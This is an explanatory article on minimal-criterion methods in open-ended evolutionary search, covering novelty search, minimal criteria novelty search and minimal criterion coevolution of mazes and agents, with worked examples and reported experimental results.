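# Minimal criteria as a loose constraint on open-ended search

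## What is a minimal criterion, and why replace a score with one?

A minimal criterion is a test that an individual in an evolutionary search must pass before it may reproduce. An individual that passes is viable, and passing by a wide margin brings no advantage. Most evolutionary algorithms instead give every individual a score and breed from the highest scorers. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists then at the University of Central Florida, proposed the minimal criterion in 2010, after two years of arguing that a score can keep a search from reaching what the score measures. The idea belongs to research on open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new and more complex things without a final goal.

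### Evolutionary search and deception

An evolutionary algorithm solves problems by crudely imitating breeding. It creates a population of candidate solutions, tests each one, picks some as parents, and copies them with small random changes, called mutations. The offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Selection, the choice of parents, normally depends on a fitness function, a score that ranks individuals by how well they do the task. If the task is to drive a robot out of a maze, the obvious fitness function is how close the robot is to the exit when time runs out.

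Mazes also show how the obvious score can fail. Suppose one corridor ends at a wall just short of the exit, and the true route starts by leading away from the exit. Robots that drive into the dead end score well. Any descendant that turns back scores worse at first, so it leaves no offspring, and the population gets stuck at the wall. Researchers call such a problem deceptive. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses the word for any problem in which a reasonable algorithm, following its score, will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Its everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart doesn't free them and escaping starts with pushing them further in.

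Pushing the fingers in is a stepping stone, an intermediate form that makes a later discovery reachable, often without looking like progress. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that breeds creatures for walking speed and by chance produces a precursor to wings. The precursor doesn't make the creature walk faster, so the algorithm discards it.

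Engineers can counter deception by forcing the population to stay diverse, scoring several objectives at once, or leading the search through a series of graded tasks. Lehman and Stanley object that the first two still guide the search with a misleading score, while the third works only if the designer already knows the stepping stones. Designers usually don't know them when the goal is ambitious.

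### Selecting for novelty

In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed dropping the fitness function. Their method, novelty search, selects individuals for behaving differently from earlier ones. In a maze, a robot that crashes into a wall no earlier robot has hit earns a high score, whether or not that wall is near the exit. Once the population has used up the easy ways of crashing, only a robot that avoids the first wall can do anything new.

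To apply this, a designer first chooses a behaviour description, which is the set of measurements the algorithm uses to compare individuals. In the maze experiments it was the place where the robot stopped. Many different controllers stop at the same place, so an effectively infinite space of controllers shrinks to a manageable space of behaviours. This is Lehman and Stanley's main answer to the suspicion that novelty search is just exhaustive search. The algorithm also keeps an archive of past behaviours, which discourages the population from returning to them. In the original version, an individual enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a set level. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) notes that other versions archive individuals at random.

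The novelty score is the average distance from an individual to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new individual, μ₁ to μₖ are the k individuals in the archive and current population whose behaviour is most similar to that of x, and dist is the distance between two behaviour descriptions. The experimenter chooses k by trial and error.

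Suppose k is 2 and earlier robots in a straight corridor stopped at 2, 3, 4 and 9 metres. A new robot that stops at 3.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.5. Another stops at 7 metres, 2 metres from one neighbour and 3 from the next, and scores the average, 2.5. The second robot is far more likely to become a parent. The score doesn't depend on where the exit is. It also changes as the archive grows. Once the robot at 7 metres has been added, a later one that stops at 7.5 metres scores only 1.

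Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with ordinary selection by evolving small neural networks to steer the robot through two mazes, changing only the scoring rule. On the easier maze, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and fitness about 56,000. On the harder, more deceptive maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, selection for closeness to the exit in 3, and random selection in 4. The sensible-looking score was therefore no better than random selection on that maze, and the failure of random selection shows that novelty search did not succeed by random wandering.

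A behaviour description has to distinguish the intermediate behaviours that can lead to a solution. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, two robots in opposite corners could look identical, and novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

### Novelty without limits

Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so that a robot could drive out into the empty space around it. Novelty search now succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, a drastic drop, and fitness-based search succeeded in 2. In open space, every slightly different heading takes a robot somewhere new, so a lineage can keep earning high novelty scores without ever evolving the ability to steer around a wall. Most of the search then takes place in a vast region that has nothing to do with mazes.

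The problem is general enough that *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes novelty search as becoming "lost in unrestricted domains". *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) warns that too much detail in the behaviour description can similarly draw evolution towards behaviours irrelevant to the task. In the enclosed maze, however, Lehman and Stanley lengthened the description from one position to 200 positions along the robot's path and saw no significant loss. The most likely explanation is that the walls, together with a method that tries simple networks before complicated ones, had already excluded most of the pointless variety.

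Whether endless wandering outside the maze counts as open-ended search depends on the definition. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that researchers have not fully agreed on one, but that in artificial life the term usually means the ongoing production of novel, adaptive structures with no built-in ceiling on diversity or complexity. Lehman and Stanley chose a weaker definition, taken from Russell Standish, in which an open-ended system is one that continues to produce novel forms, whether or not they are adaptive. By that definition, the wandering robots would qualify for as long as they kept finding new places to stop.

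*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended, relative to an observer, if its products are both novel and learnable. Products are novel if an observer who stops updating finds later ones harder and harder to predict. They are learnable if an observer who has seen more of the history predicts them better. A television that jumps between unrelated channels may offer novelty, but its output isn't learnable because past channels don't help predict the next one. Neither condition requires the products to be useful, so a designer who wants useful products has to add that requirement separately.

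### The argument from nature

Lehman and Stanley proposed in 2010 to make a minimal criterion a condition on reproduction. Their model was natural evolution, where an organism need only survive and reproduce. A bacterium, a tapeworm and an oak all meet this requirement in very different ways, and evolution has produced more and more ways of meeting it over time. The algorithmic version, minimal criteria novelty search (MCNS), gives a novelty score only to individuals that meet the criterion. In the maze with missing outer walls, a designer might require a robot to finish inside the maze. This would exclude robots that end up outside without specifying which way to turn inside.

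The proposal draws on a biological claim that complexity can grow without selection for complexity. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gives the best-known version in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*. Life began about as simple as it could be, at what he calls a "left wall" of minimal complexity. Nothing simpler could survive, so life could only expand towards greater complexity, and lineages occasionally did so by chance. The most complex organisms alive at any time therefore tended to be more complex than those before them, although bacteria remained the most common form of life and many lineages, including parasites, became simpler. Gould cites two early tests, on mammalian vertebrae and ammonite shells, that found no tendency to favor complexity. His left wall is close to a minimal criterion because it marks the least a cell needs to reproduce.

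The geneticist Michael Lynch goes further, arguing that elaborate genomes and cells arose in certain lineages because selection there was weak. In small populations chance outweighs selection, so complications that reduce fitness survive where stronger selection would have removed them. If that is right, intense selection removes stepping stones in nature much as a fitness function does in a maze. Lynch repeated the argument in a 2025 paper against a proposed law of increasing complexity, and Why Evolution Is True's *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025) quotes the paper at length.

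Many biologists disagree with this view. Lehman and Stanley called it "growing yet controversial" in 2011, and it is still disputed. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* defends a non-selective route to complexity, but it reports that biologists usually recognise natural selection as the only force that can raise complexity systematically. It adds that recent studies have documented selection doing so in arms races between species and in competition for mates. *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* also treats the relative importance of selection and chance as disputed.

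The analogy is also imperfect because organisms do not merely pass or fail at reproducing. Some leave more offspring than others, and natural selection consists in that difference, so organisms that meet the criterion "survive and reproduce" are still competing. The criterion may also be hard to meet. In *Mapping life’s disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, Dera, Nardin and colleagues (2026) compared the shapes of 839 living species with more than 15,000 artificial ones. They found that life occupies about 0.04 per cent of the range of possible forms, which they attribute to physical, metabolic and developmental limits.

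These objections don't rule out the minimal criterion as an engineering idea. An algorithm can remove competition among individuals that meet the criterion, even if such competition has always existed in nature, and experiments can test whether this improves the search. The biology inspires the method but is little evidence that it works.

Stanley and Lisa Soros gave the criterion a larger role in 2014. They listed it first among four conditions they thought necessary for open-ended evolution, and built an artificial world, Chromaria, to test them. They required the criterion to be nontrivial and evolution to begin from a seed, an individual that already meets it. They offered the list as a hypothesis, and Stanley has since loosened one of the other conditions.

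### Thresholds, rankings and maxima

A search with a minimal criterion needs a seed because, if nobody in the population passes, the criterion gives no guidance about how to start passing. Suppose the criterion requires a walking robot to cover at least 3 metres. Robots that cover 4 and 40 metres both pass, and the criterion does not distinguish between them. A robot that covers 2.9 metres is as ineligible as one that falls over at the start. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes such a threshold as having no gradient, meaning no slope that a search can follow towards better results. It connects this with Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means accepting what is good enough instead of holding out for the best.

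Ranking robots by distance always favours the one that travels farther, so the selection pressure never stops. A robot that covers 40 metres beats one that covers 4, but it loses in a later population where every rival covers 50. Its rank depends on the other robots, whereas under a fixed threshold that it meets, it would stay viable however far the others travelled.

Maximising an objective means ranking individuals on the assumption that more is always better. A search that maximises distance favours an individual that travels another metre, even if it loses balance, economy or anything else the score omits. Ranking can also be used without such an objective. Novelty search ranks individuals and breeds from the top, but a behaviour becomes less novel once the search has explored others like it, so the population has no fixed optimum to converge on. MCNS combines this kind of ranking with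 a threshold. Only individuals that meet the criterion are eligible for selection, and they are ranked by novelty.

Systems described as having no fitness function can still combine a minimal criterion with competition, which is easy to overlook. *Genesis* (2026), a platform for artificial evolution, requires its digital organisms to satisfy fixed physical constraints, including a metabolic cost that grows with the length of the genome. It then chooses among the survivors by comparing their energy efficiency, resource gathering and the stability of their interactions, so the organisms still compete without a single score. Dropping the score has also not been enough to produce open-ended growth. No experiment has yet passed the platform's stricter test, which is a sustained rise in the complexity of the organisms' expressed traits.

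A threshold can require one property, such as safety, without making it the purpose of the search. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, worry that AI systems that generate novelty without a fixed objective are hard to predict and steer. They call a system's product acceptably safe when its estimated risk is at or below a chosen limit, a definition that already has the form of a threshold. Human approval could take the same form, with a person's yes or no as the test. Could a minimal criterion require safety or approval of everything that reproduces and leave the search otherwise free?

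## How does novelty search with a minimal criterion work?

The earliest evidence of how a threshold affects a search comes from *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), in which Lehman and Stanley tried minimal criteria novelty search (MCNS) on two mazes. MCNS changes only the scoring in novelty search, and most of its strengths and weaknesses follow from that change.

### The algorithm step by step

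One generation of MCNS runs as follows:

1. Evaluate every individual by letting it act, and record its behaviour description.
2. Test whether the individual meets the criterion.
3. If it fails, set its novelty to zero and replace its behaviour description with a dummy, a placeholder that all failures share.
4. If it passes, score its novelty as usual.
5. Select the highest scorers as parents, mutate copies of them, and start again with the offspring.

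Smith, Tokarchuk and Wiggins, in *Harnessing Phenotypic Diversity towards Multiple Independent Objectives*, put the scoring rule in two lines, which in the notation used earlier are:

score(x) = ρ(x) if x meets the criterion

score(x) = 0 if it does not

In the earlier corridor example, robots had stopped at 2, 3, 4 and 9 metres. If the corridor is 10 metres long and open at the far end, a robot could leave it and stop at 30 metres. That robot would be 21 metres from its nearest neighbour and 26 from the next, so with k = 2 its novelty would be 23.5. The robot that stopped at 7 metres scored only 2.5, so plain novelty search would favour the robot at 30 metres as a parent. If the minimal criterion is that a robot must stop inside the corridor, the robot at 30 metres scores 0 and the robot at 7 metres is the better parent.

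The dummy behaviour is needed because novelty is measured by comparing individuals, so failures could distort the scores of those that pass. A robot that stops just inside the open end would look ordinary if many failed robots had stopped just outside it. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius point out in *Constrained Novelty Search* that it isn't obvious how to penalise a failure in novelty search. One could reduce its own score or the distance that other individuals gain by differing from it. With a dummy far from any real behaviour, failed robots don't count as close neighbours of any that passed.

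### Random search until something passes

The last step works only if at least one individual scores above zero. When the whole population fails the criterion, every individual scores zero and the algorithm picks parents at random. Mutation still changes the population, but selection doesn't favour individuals that nearly pass, so the search has to find its first viable individual by chance. If a fraction p of random individuals would pass, independent random draws need 1/p attempts on average to find one. That is about 33 attempts when 3 per cent pass and 100,000 when 10 in a million do.

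Liapis and colleagues measured how much this matters by evolving maps for a strategy game. A map was viable if open paths connected every player's base to every other base and to every resource. To estimate how rare viable maps were, they generated a million random maps in each of three sizes. They then ran each method 50 times for 100 generations, with a population of 100 maps. In one set of runs they made offspring mainly by recombination, which splices two parent maps together, and in another they only mutated single parents. The last three columns show how many of the 50 runs found at least one viable map.

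| Map size | Viable maps per million random ones | MCNS, recombination | MCNS, mutation only | Plain novelty search, recombination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (8 by 8 tiles) | about 30,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Medium (12 by 12) | 852 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
| Large (16 by 16) | 10 | 7 | 50 | 34 |

A run produced roughly 10,000 maps. At the large size, 10,000 independent random draws would have just under a 10 per cent chance of including a viable map. MCNS with recombination found one in 14 per cent of runs, so it did about as well as blind sampling. Plain novelty search did much better at this stage because it kept moving to maps unlike the ones it had already tried.

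All 50 runs with mutation alone found a viable large map, after about 20 generations on average, although selection was just as random as before. Repeated mutation evidently produces viable maps far more often than generating fresh random maps does. So the rarity of viable individuals is only a rough guide to how long a search will take to find one, and how offspring vary can matter more.

### Seeds and fragile seeds

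Lehman and Stanley address a demanding criterion by putting a seed into the starting population. The designer can build the seed by hand or evolve it beforehand. Evolving it may reintroduce a fitness function in this preliminary stage, but not in the search that follows.

A seed doesn't help much if it is fragile, meaning that most small changes to it produce offspring that fail. Lehman and Stanley gave this as a limitation of the method. *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (Charity, Rajesh and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. It used a version of MCNS to furnish a one-room house for a simulated person, and the seed was a room with a toilet, a bed and a fridge. If a mutation removed any of these without adding something that met the same need, the occupant could not survive and the house scored zero.

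Only deletions could make this seed fail the criterion. Mutations added objects three times as often as they deleted them, and a room with a second source of food could lose the fridge and still pass. The search could therefore add substitutes before it removed the original objects. If nearly every possible change to a seed makes it fail, the search can't build up substitutes this way, and the population may stay close to the seed for a long time.

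Offspring also continue to fail the criterion after the search has moved away from the seed. Charity and colleagues scored each house from 0 to 1 by how well it met the occupant's needs, and in one version they set the pass mark at 0.2. After 1,000 generations the population's average score was 0.162, still below the pass mark, so many offspring must still have been failing. The criterion still had an effect, since the average under plain novelty search was 0.033.

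The same runs ended with about 62 novel houses under a criterion and 181 without one, while the best house scored about the same either way. Plain novelty search counted a house as novel whether or not anyone could live in it, and its low average score suggests that most of its houses were uninhabitable, so the difference of 119 houses should not be read as a loss of good designs.

### The two maze experiments

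In 2010 Lehman and Stanley compared MCNS with plain novelty search and with ordinary selection by a fitness function. They ran each method 100 times on each maze, with a population of 500 and a limit of 500,000 evaluations per run, equivalent to 1,000 generations.

One maze was open, like the one in which plain novelty search had failed before, and the criterion required a robot to end its run inside the walls.

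The other maze had two goals, and the criterion required a robot to reach the first. Among robots that did so, MCNS selected for novelty as usual and did not reward progress towards the second goal.

MCNS solved both mazes more often than either of its rivals, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01, Fisher's exact test). Lehman and Stanley published the success rates only as curves, so any percentage read from them is approximate. The p-value doesn't show how large the differences were either, because with 100 runs per method, 18 successes against 5 would give p < 0.01, and so would 90 against 5. The experiments are good evidence that the criterion helped in these mazes, but much weaker evidence of how much it helped.

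The open maze result is the less surprising of the two, since the criterion in effect replaces the missing walls.

### Keeping an ability while others grow

Unlike a wall, the threshold in the two-goal maze could preserve one ability while the robots developed others that it didn't require. Once some robots could reach the first goal, only robots with that ability could reproduce. Offspring that lost it through mutation were excluded, however unusual their behaviour was, but mutations could change anything else. Selection for novelty then spread the population across different behaviours that all included reaching the first goal, and some of these led on to the second.

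Plain novelty search offers no such protection. Reaching the first goal is novel the first few times, but after that nothing in the search favors robots that can still do it. In Liapis and colleagues' experiments with game maps, for example, plain novelty search often found a single viable map in one generation and lost it in the next. On medium maps, its final populations of 100 contained about one viable map on average. MCNS was slower to find a viable map, but in the runs where it found one, about 95 of the final 100 were viable.

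Preserving an ability without rewarding it is probably the most important thing that MCNS adds. A fitness function can preserve an ability by rewarding it, but must then weigh that ability against everything else in the score. Lehman and Stanley demonstrated the effect with only a single simple skill in a simulated maze, so it's unclear how well it would hold for a skill that is harder to keep.

### Excluding a region or demanding a skill

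Lehman and Stanley's two criteria have the same logical form but differ greatly in what a robot must do to pass. In the open maze, a robot must end its run inside the walls, so even one that never moves passes. This criterion only excludes a region of behaviour. Random robots can often pass such a test, in which case the search needs no seed. In the other maze, a robot must reach the first goal, so one that never moves fails, and random robots will seldom have the skill to pass.

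Excluding a region is easier, but it helps only if the remaining space is small enough to explore. Smith and colleagues independently tested the stay-inside criterion in mazes with six exits, giving each method 50 runs. When the mazes had solid outer walls, MCNS and novelty search produced identical results because every robot met the criterion. In a small maze that robots could leave, plain novelty search failed to find any exit in 25 of its 50 runs, while MCNS failed in only 2.

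Smith and colleagues then made the open maze ten times wider, and the advantage disappeared. MCNS found no exit in 41 runs, compared with 34 for plain novelty search. A gap of seven runs could easily be chance, so it is poor evidence that the criterion did harm, but the criterion clearly no longer helped. Much of the added space was inside the maze but irrelevant to reaching an exit, and a robot could wander through it and still meet the criterion. Smith and colleagues also suspect that many robots were still leaving the maze altogether. Giving the search more direction did help. The number of runs that found no exit fell from 41 to 20 when they combined the criterion with a rule that gave the highest score to whichever robot had come closest to each exit.

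A criterion that requires a skill narrows the search much further, but the designer has to know which skill to require. In the two-goal maze, Lehman and Stanley knew that the first goal was part of the task, so they supplied a stepping stone themselves, despite their earlier objection to graded tasks. Even the milder criterion in the open maze depended on knowing something about the goal, since it would have excluded every solution if the only route to the exit had led outside. Both experiments therefore test whether a well-chosen criterion improves a search, not whether a designer with no destination in mind could choose one well.

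### The cost of a bad criterion

Lehman and Stanley concede that a minimal criterion needs as much care as a fitness function. The search wanders if the criterion is too loose, as in the enlarged maze, while a criterion that is too strict leaves nothing to select, or a viable set too small for selection by novelty to have much effect.

A strict criterion can also split the viable set into disconnected pieces. If two good designs differ by two changes, and either change alone makes the design fail, MCNS can get from one to the other only if both changes happen in the same mutation, because a design with only one of them can't reproduce while viable designs exist. Liapis and colleagues warn that this can trap a search in a small, isolated group of viable designs, and their own method keeps failed designs in a second population. A seed doesn't solve this problem, and may even determine which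 group the search is stuck in.

The criterion in MCNS also stays fixed throughout the search. A criterion that was hard to meet at the start may be trivial after a few hundred generations, when nearly all individuals descend from ones that met it. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* describes a variant that raises the criterion as the population improves, but the criterion is a minimum fitness score, so the designer still has to write a fitness function.

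## How can two populations set each other's criteria?

A criterion can keep pace with a search if it depends on something that is also evolving. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, tried this with mazes and simulated robots that drive through them. A robot may reproduce if it solves enough of the current mazes, and a maze may reproduce if enough of the current robots solve it. Neither population has a fitness function or a novelty score. They call the method minimal criterion coevolution (MCC). In coevolution, two populations evolve while affecting each other's chances of reproducing.

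### The two criteria and the queue

The designer decides how many is enough. Let S(a, m) be 1 if agent a reaches the exit of maze m in the time allowed, and 0 if it doesn't. With p mazes and q agents in the current populations, the two criteria are:

agent a passes if S(a, m₁) + S(a, m₂) + … + S(a, mₚ) ≥ s

maze m passes if S(a₁, m) + S(a₂, m) + … + S(a_q, m) ≥ t

In the maze experiment, s and t were both 1, so an agent met its criterion by solving one maze, and a maze met its criterion if one agent solved it. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) reports these values and introduces a later algorithm inspired partly by MCC.

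Each population waits in a queue of limited length, and the search repeats these steps for both queues:

1. Take a batch of parents from the front of the queue, make mutated copies of them, and send the parents to the back.
2. Test each child against the other population.
3. Add the children that pass to the back of the queue and discard the rest.
4. If the queue is now too long, remove its oldest members.

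The queue replaces selection by rank. All its members have already passed the test, so they can take turns as parents. An agent that solves ten mazes gets no more turns than one that solves a single maze. The oldest members are removed first, so a clumsy agent doesn't lose its place to a better one. Since only children are tested, an agent can stay in the queue for a while after the maze it solved to qualify has been removed.

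MCC needs seeds for the same reason MCNS does. If no agent can solve any maze, neither population can reproduce. The seeds are easy to make here because the starting mazes can be almost empty, and an agent that can get around one wall is much easier to evolve than one that can cross a difficult maze. A short preliminary run of novelty search, for example, could produce these first agents.

Even when agents take turns reproducing, one agent's descendants can fill a queue. If most mutations of one agent still pass and most mutations of another fail, the first will leave far more descendants, even though neither has a higher score. To prevent this, the algorithm can sort each population into species, which are groups of individuals with similar genomes, and give each species its own share of the places. A new agent then replaces an old member of its own species. This protects rare designs, but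 the designer has to choose a measure of genetic distance and the algorithm has to compute it.

### One round by hand

Suppose three new agents and three new mazes are waiting to be tested on each other, with both thresholds set at 1. Maze 1 is a straight corridor, maze 2 has a corner, and in maze 3 a wall seals off the exit. The results are:

| | Maze 1 (straight) | Maze 2 (corner) | Maze 3 (sealed) | Mazes solved |
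|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | solves | solves | fails | 2 |
| Agent B | solves | fails | fails | 1 |
| Agent C | fails | fails | fails | 0 |
| Agents that solve it | 2 | 1 | 0 | |

Agents A and B and mazes 1 and 2 pass, and the search discards agent C and maze 3. A solved twice as many mazes as B, but both join the queue and are equally eligible to reproduce. The corner maze and the corridor are also equally eligible, although fewer agents can solve the corner maze.

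Mutation may produce an unsolvable maze at any time, but the maze will have no offspring because no agent can ever solve it, however much the agents improve. The rule therefore removes impossible mazes without a separate program to check whether a path to the exit exists.

Suppose maze 2 produces two children in the next round, mazes 4 and 5. Maze 4 has a second corner. Agent A can turn twice, so it solves the maze, and that one success is enough for maze 4 to pass. Maze 5 has three corners, and neither A nor B can solve it, so the search discards it as well, although it has a path to the exit. Perhaps A's next child could have solved it. MCC discards mazes that are slightly too hard for the current agents along with mazes that are impossible.

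Wang and colleagues consider this a serious weakness. They imagine a challenge slightly harder than one the population has already solved, which an agent could master with reasonable practice. MCC deletes it because no agent solves it immediately. Their own algorithm keeps challenges that look likely to become solvable with some training, so it needs a way to judge which ones are promising. MCC avoids that requirement, but it discards many mazes that might have been useful a little later.

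### Neither opponents nor teammates

In competitive coevolution, individuals earn their score by beating others. Predators might evolve to catch prey while the prey evolve to escape, so each side's improvement makes the other's task harder. Such arms races often fail. In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca describe endless cycles in which agents discover a behaviour, forget it and discover it again. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) describes two other dangers, the collapse of one side and a stable equilibrium in which both sides stop innovating. One side can collapse when the other improves too fast. If every predator catches every prey, all the prey get the same low score, and selection can't favour the ones that nearly escaped.

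If mazes were scored on how many agents they defeated, the best maze would be one with a sealed exit. In MCC that maze cannot reproduce, so selection does not favour mazes that defeat every agent. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* accordingly classes the coevolution of agents and their environments as not strictly adversarial.

MCC also differs from ordinary cooperative coevolution, which Gomes, Mariano and Christensen describe in *Novelty-Driven Cooperative Coevolution* as evolving several populations whose members fit together as parts of one solution, such as the different robots in a team. An individual's score is usually its team's performance. In MCC, a maze and the agent that solves it help each other reproduce, but the algorithm does not score the pair, and the agent need not solve the maze quickly or gracefully.

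MCC has some built-in protection against collapse, because it keeps the difficulty of the mazes close to the ability of the agents. If the agents can solve nearly every maze, the maze criterion excludes almost nothing, so mutations can add walls freely until some mazes are too hard again. If the mazes become too hard, their children fail the criterion, and the easier mazes already in the queue continue to reproduce.

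This protection doesn't extend to the other two failures. Once old mazes leave the queue, agents no longer need to be able to solve them, so they can still forget solutions and rediscover them later. The two populations can also reach an equilibrium in which moderately easy mazes and moderately good agents keep meeting each other's criteria, since neither population is required to change.

### Variety without measuring novelty

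MCC checks only whether an agent reached an exit. It doesn't compare where agents stopped or which routes they took, so it needs neither the behaviour description nor the archive used in novelty search. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose what to measure, which is one of the hardest choices in novelty search.

MCC produces variety because individuals don't compete on merit. Two agents that solve the same maze by different routes can both reproduce, and so can their viable descendants. Each new maze also gives agents another way to qualify, and each new kind of agent may make another kind of maze viable. Over time, the populations can spread through many combinations of mazes and agents.

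But MCC only allows individuals to differ from earlier ones and doesn't reward them for it, as novelty search does, so the population drifts and tends to change more slowly. If each generation adds or removes one wall with equal probability, a line of mazes will typically be about 10 walls from where it began after 100 generations, and about 100 walls away after 10,000. A line that added a wall every generation would be 100 and 10,000 walls away. Real mutations are more complicated, but undirected change is generally slow because many steps undo earlier ones.

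In MCC, the designer still decides how mutation can change a maze, what the agents can sense, how long they have to reach the exit, and what counts as solving it. These choices determine which differences can exist, but the designer no longer specifies a formula for how different two behaviours are.

### From fixed mazes to growing ones

Brant and Stanley tested whether two such criteria could produce results that were both functional and diverse. Their agents were small neural networks evolved with NEAT, which starts with simple networks and adds neurons and connections through mutation. The mazes became more complex during the search, and agents that could solve them kept appearing. A single run produced a broad range of maze layouts and successful routes.

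An ordinary search can produce many different solutions if an experimenter runs it many times and changes the problem between runs, but MCC kept many problems and their solutions going together in a single search. The result supports the modest claim that the two criteria can sustain a diverse search without an archive. Brant and Stanley called MCC only "a step towards genuinely open-ended algorithms".

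The mazes in that experiment had a fixed outer size, and their corridors had to be wide enough for the robot, so they could hold only so many useful walls and turns. Maze complexity would eventually have plateaued however well the agents did, and it would have been unclear whether the algorithm or the maze size was the cause.

Brant and Stanley removed that ceiling in their 2019 follow-up, *Benchmarking Open-Endedness in Minimal Criterion Coevolution*. Their new maze encoding lets mutation enlarge a maze as well as change its interior, with no upper limit on size. The mazes grew during the search, and MCC continued to find agents that solved them. The change also made the mazes useful as a benchmark, since other researchers could run a different algorithm in the same simulation, which needs little compute, and see whether its mazes kept growing too.

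This experiment is better evidence of open-endedness than the first, because the mazes had room to become more complex. It also shows that the criteria alone aren't enough to make a search open-ended. With the same criteria, maze complexity can have a fixed limit or no limit, depending on how the designer encodes a maze.

### Limiting the use of each maze

If an agent has to solve only one maze to qualify, the whole population can qualify by solving the same straight corridor, while the harder mazes survive because an unusual agent occasionally solves one. Dividing the agents into species can preserve some differences, but the division is based on genomes, and two agents with different genomes may both do nothing but drive down the corridor.

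Brant and Stanley (2020), in *Diversity preservation in minimal criterion coevolution through resource limitation*, borrowed a remedy from ecology, where a patch of food can feed only so many animals. They capped the number of agents that can qualify by solving each maze. Once a maze reaches its cap, another agent must solve a maze that still has room in order to qualify.

Suppose there are ten mazes and each can qualify at most five agents. No more than 50 agents can qualify at once, and only five of them can do so by solving the corridor. A sixth agent that solves only the corridor fails, but if it can also solve the corner maze, it can qualify there. In *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, their report on a 2021 workshop where Stanley spoke, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) explain that the cap kept agents from converging on the easiest maze and kept the mazes from all becoming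 easy. The agents spread to other mazes, and the search produced more diverse and more difficult ones.

The cap preserved diversity without any measure of genetic distance. According to *Talk*, a listener's notes on another of Stanley's lectures, the cap promotes diversity much better than enforcing separate species. This is plausible because the cap acts on what agents can do, whereas species are separated by what their genomes look like.

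It's less obvious why the cap should diversify the mazes. It applies to each maze separately, so ten near-identical copies of the corridor would still have room for 50 agents. Brant and Stanley's experiments did find a greater variety of mazes, but the cap doesn't guarantee it, and a different way of mutating mazes might give a different result.

The cap also brings back some of the competition that a minimal criterion was supposed to remove. If eight of the ten mazes are full, an agent that can solve one maze chosen at random has a 20 per cent chance of finding room in it, while an agent that can solve five has a 78 per cent chance of finding room in at least one. An agent therefore gains by solving more mazes than it needs to pass. Whether it passes also depends on how many others have solved the same mazes before it, so the same ability may be enough in one round and too little in the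 next.

An agent that solves only one maze can reproduce if few others solve it, while an agent that solves three can't if too many others already solve them, so this still differs from ranking agents by the number of mazes they solve. Selection favours rare abilities, which is closer to what novelty search rewards, but here the rarity arises from the mazes and no behaviour description is needed.

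### Robot bodies, pictures and music

By 2020 Brant had also applied MCC to robots whose bodies evolve together with the controllers that move them. A body and a controller depend on each other much as a maze and an agent do, since a body with many moving parts needs a controller that can coordinate them, and the controller needs a body that responds to it. MCC produced increasingly complex bodies along with controllers that could make them walk or otherwise travel.

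The robots are a useful second case because neither population is a set of obstacles. From the maze experiments, one could suspect that MCC works only when one population consists of problems whose difficulty is easy to adjust by adding walls. A robot's body is different because making it more complex may make it harder to control, but may also give it a better way to move.

*Minimal criterion artist collective* (2022) shows that the method can also run outside robotics, using it to generate images and music. The system needs no existing art to learn from, so much of the creative work shifts to whoever designs the medium, such as the rules that turn a genome into a picture. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models and the tasks that test them, as in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026).

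### Complexity may rise but need not

Neither criterion favours complex mazes over simple ones. If anything, the maze criterion slightly favours simple ones. A child maze with an extra wall is more likely to be discarded because no agent can solve it, while one with a wall fewer will usually pass. Wang and colleagues conclude that complexity in MCC "can only arise through drift", the accumulation of changes that selection permits but doesn't favour.

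Drift can still raise complexity, for the same reason Gould gave for its rise in the history of life. The search starts near the simplest possible maze, and a maze can't have fewer than zero walls, so most unexplored mazes are more complex. MCC also limits complexity to what the current agents can solve. As agents with new abilities appear, this limit rises and the mazes can become more complex.

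The agents are under little pressure to solve harder mazes. In the original version, an agent meets its criterion by solving even the easiest maze. A more capable agent can appear by mutation and survive, and it may make a harder maze viable. But its descendants may lose the ability without penalty if easy mazes remain. The cap on agents per maze makes this less likely because the easy mazes fill up. Even then, the agents only need to find enough mazes with room, and the system could stabilize once they have.

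A graph of growing mazes would not show why they grew. If mutation adds walls or space more often than it removes them, mazes will become larger even without selection. Running the same mutations while letting mazes reproduce at random, then comparing the growth, could separate the effect of selection from that of mutation. MCC would have to do more than match the size of the random mazes, since most of those might be unsolvable. Its distinctive achievement is that the mazes grow while agents continue to solve them.

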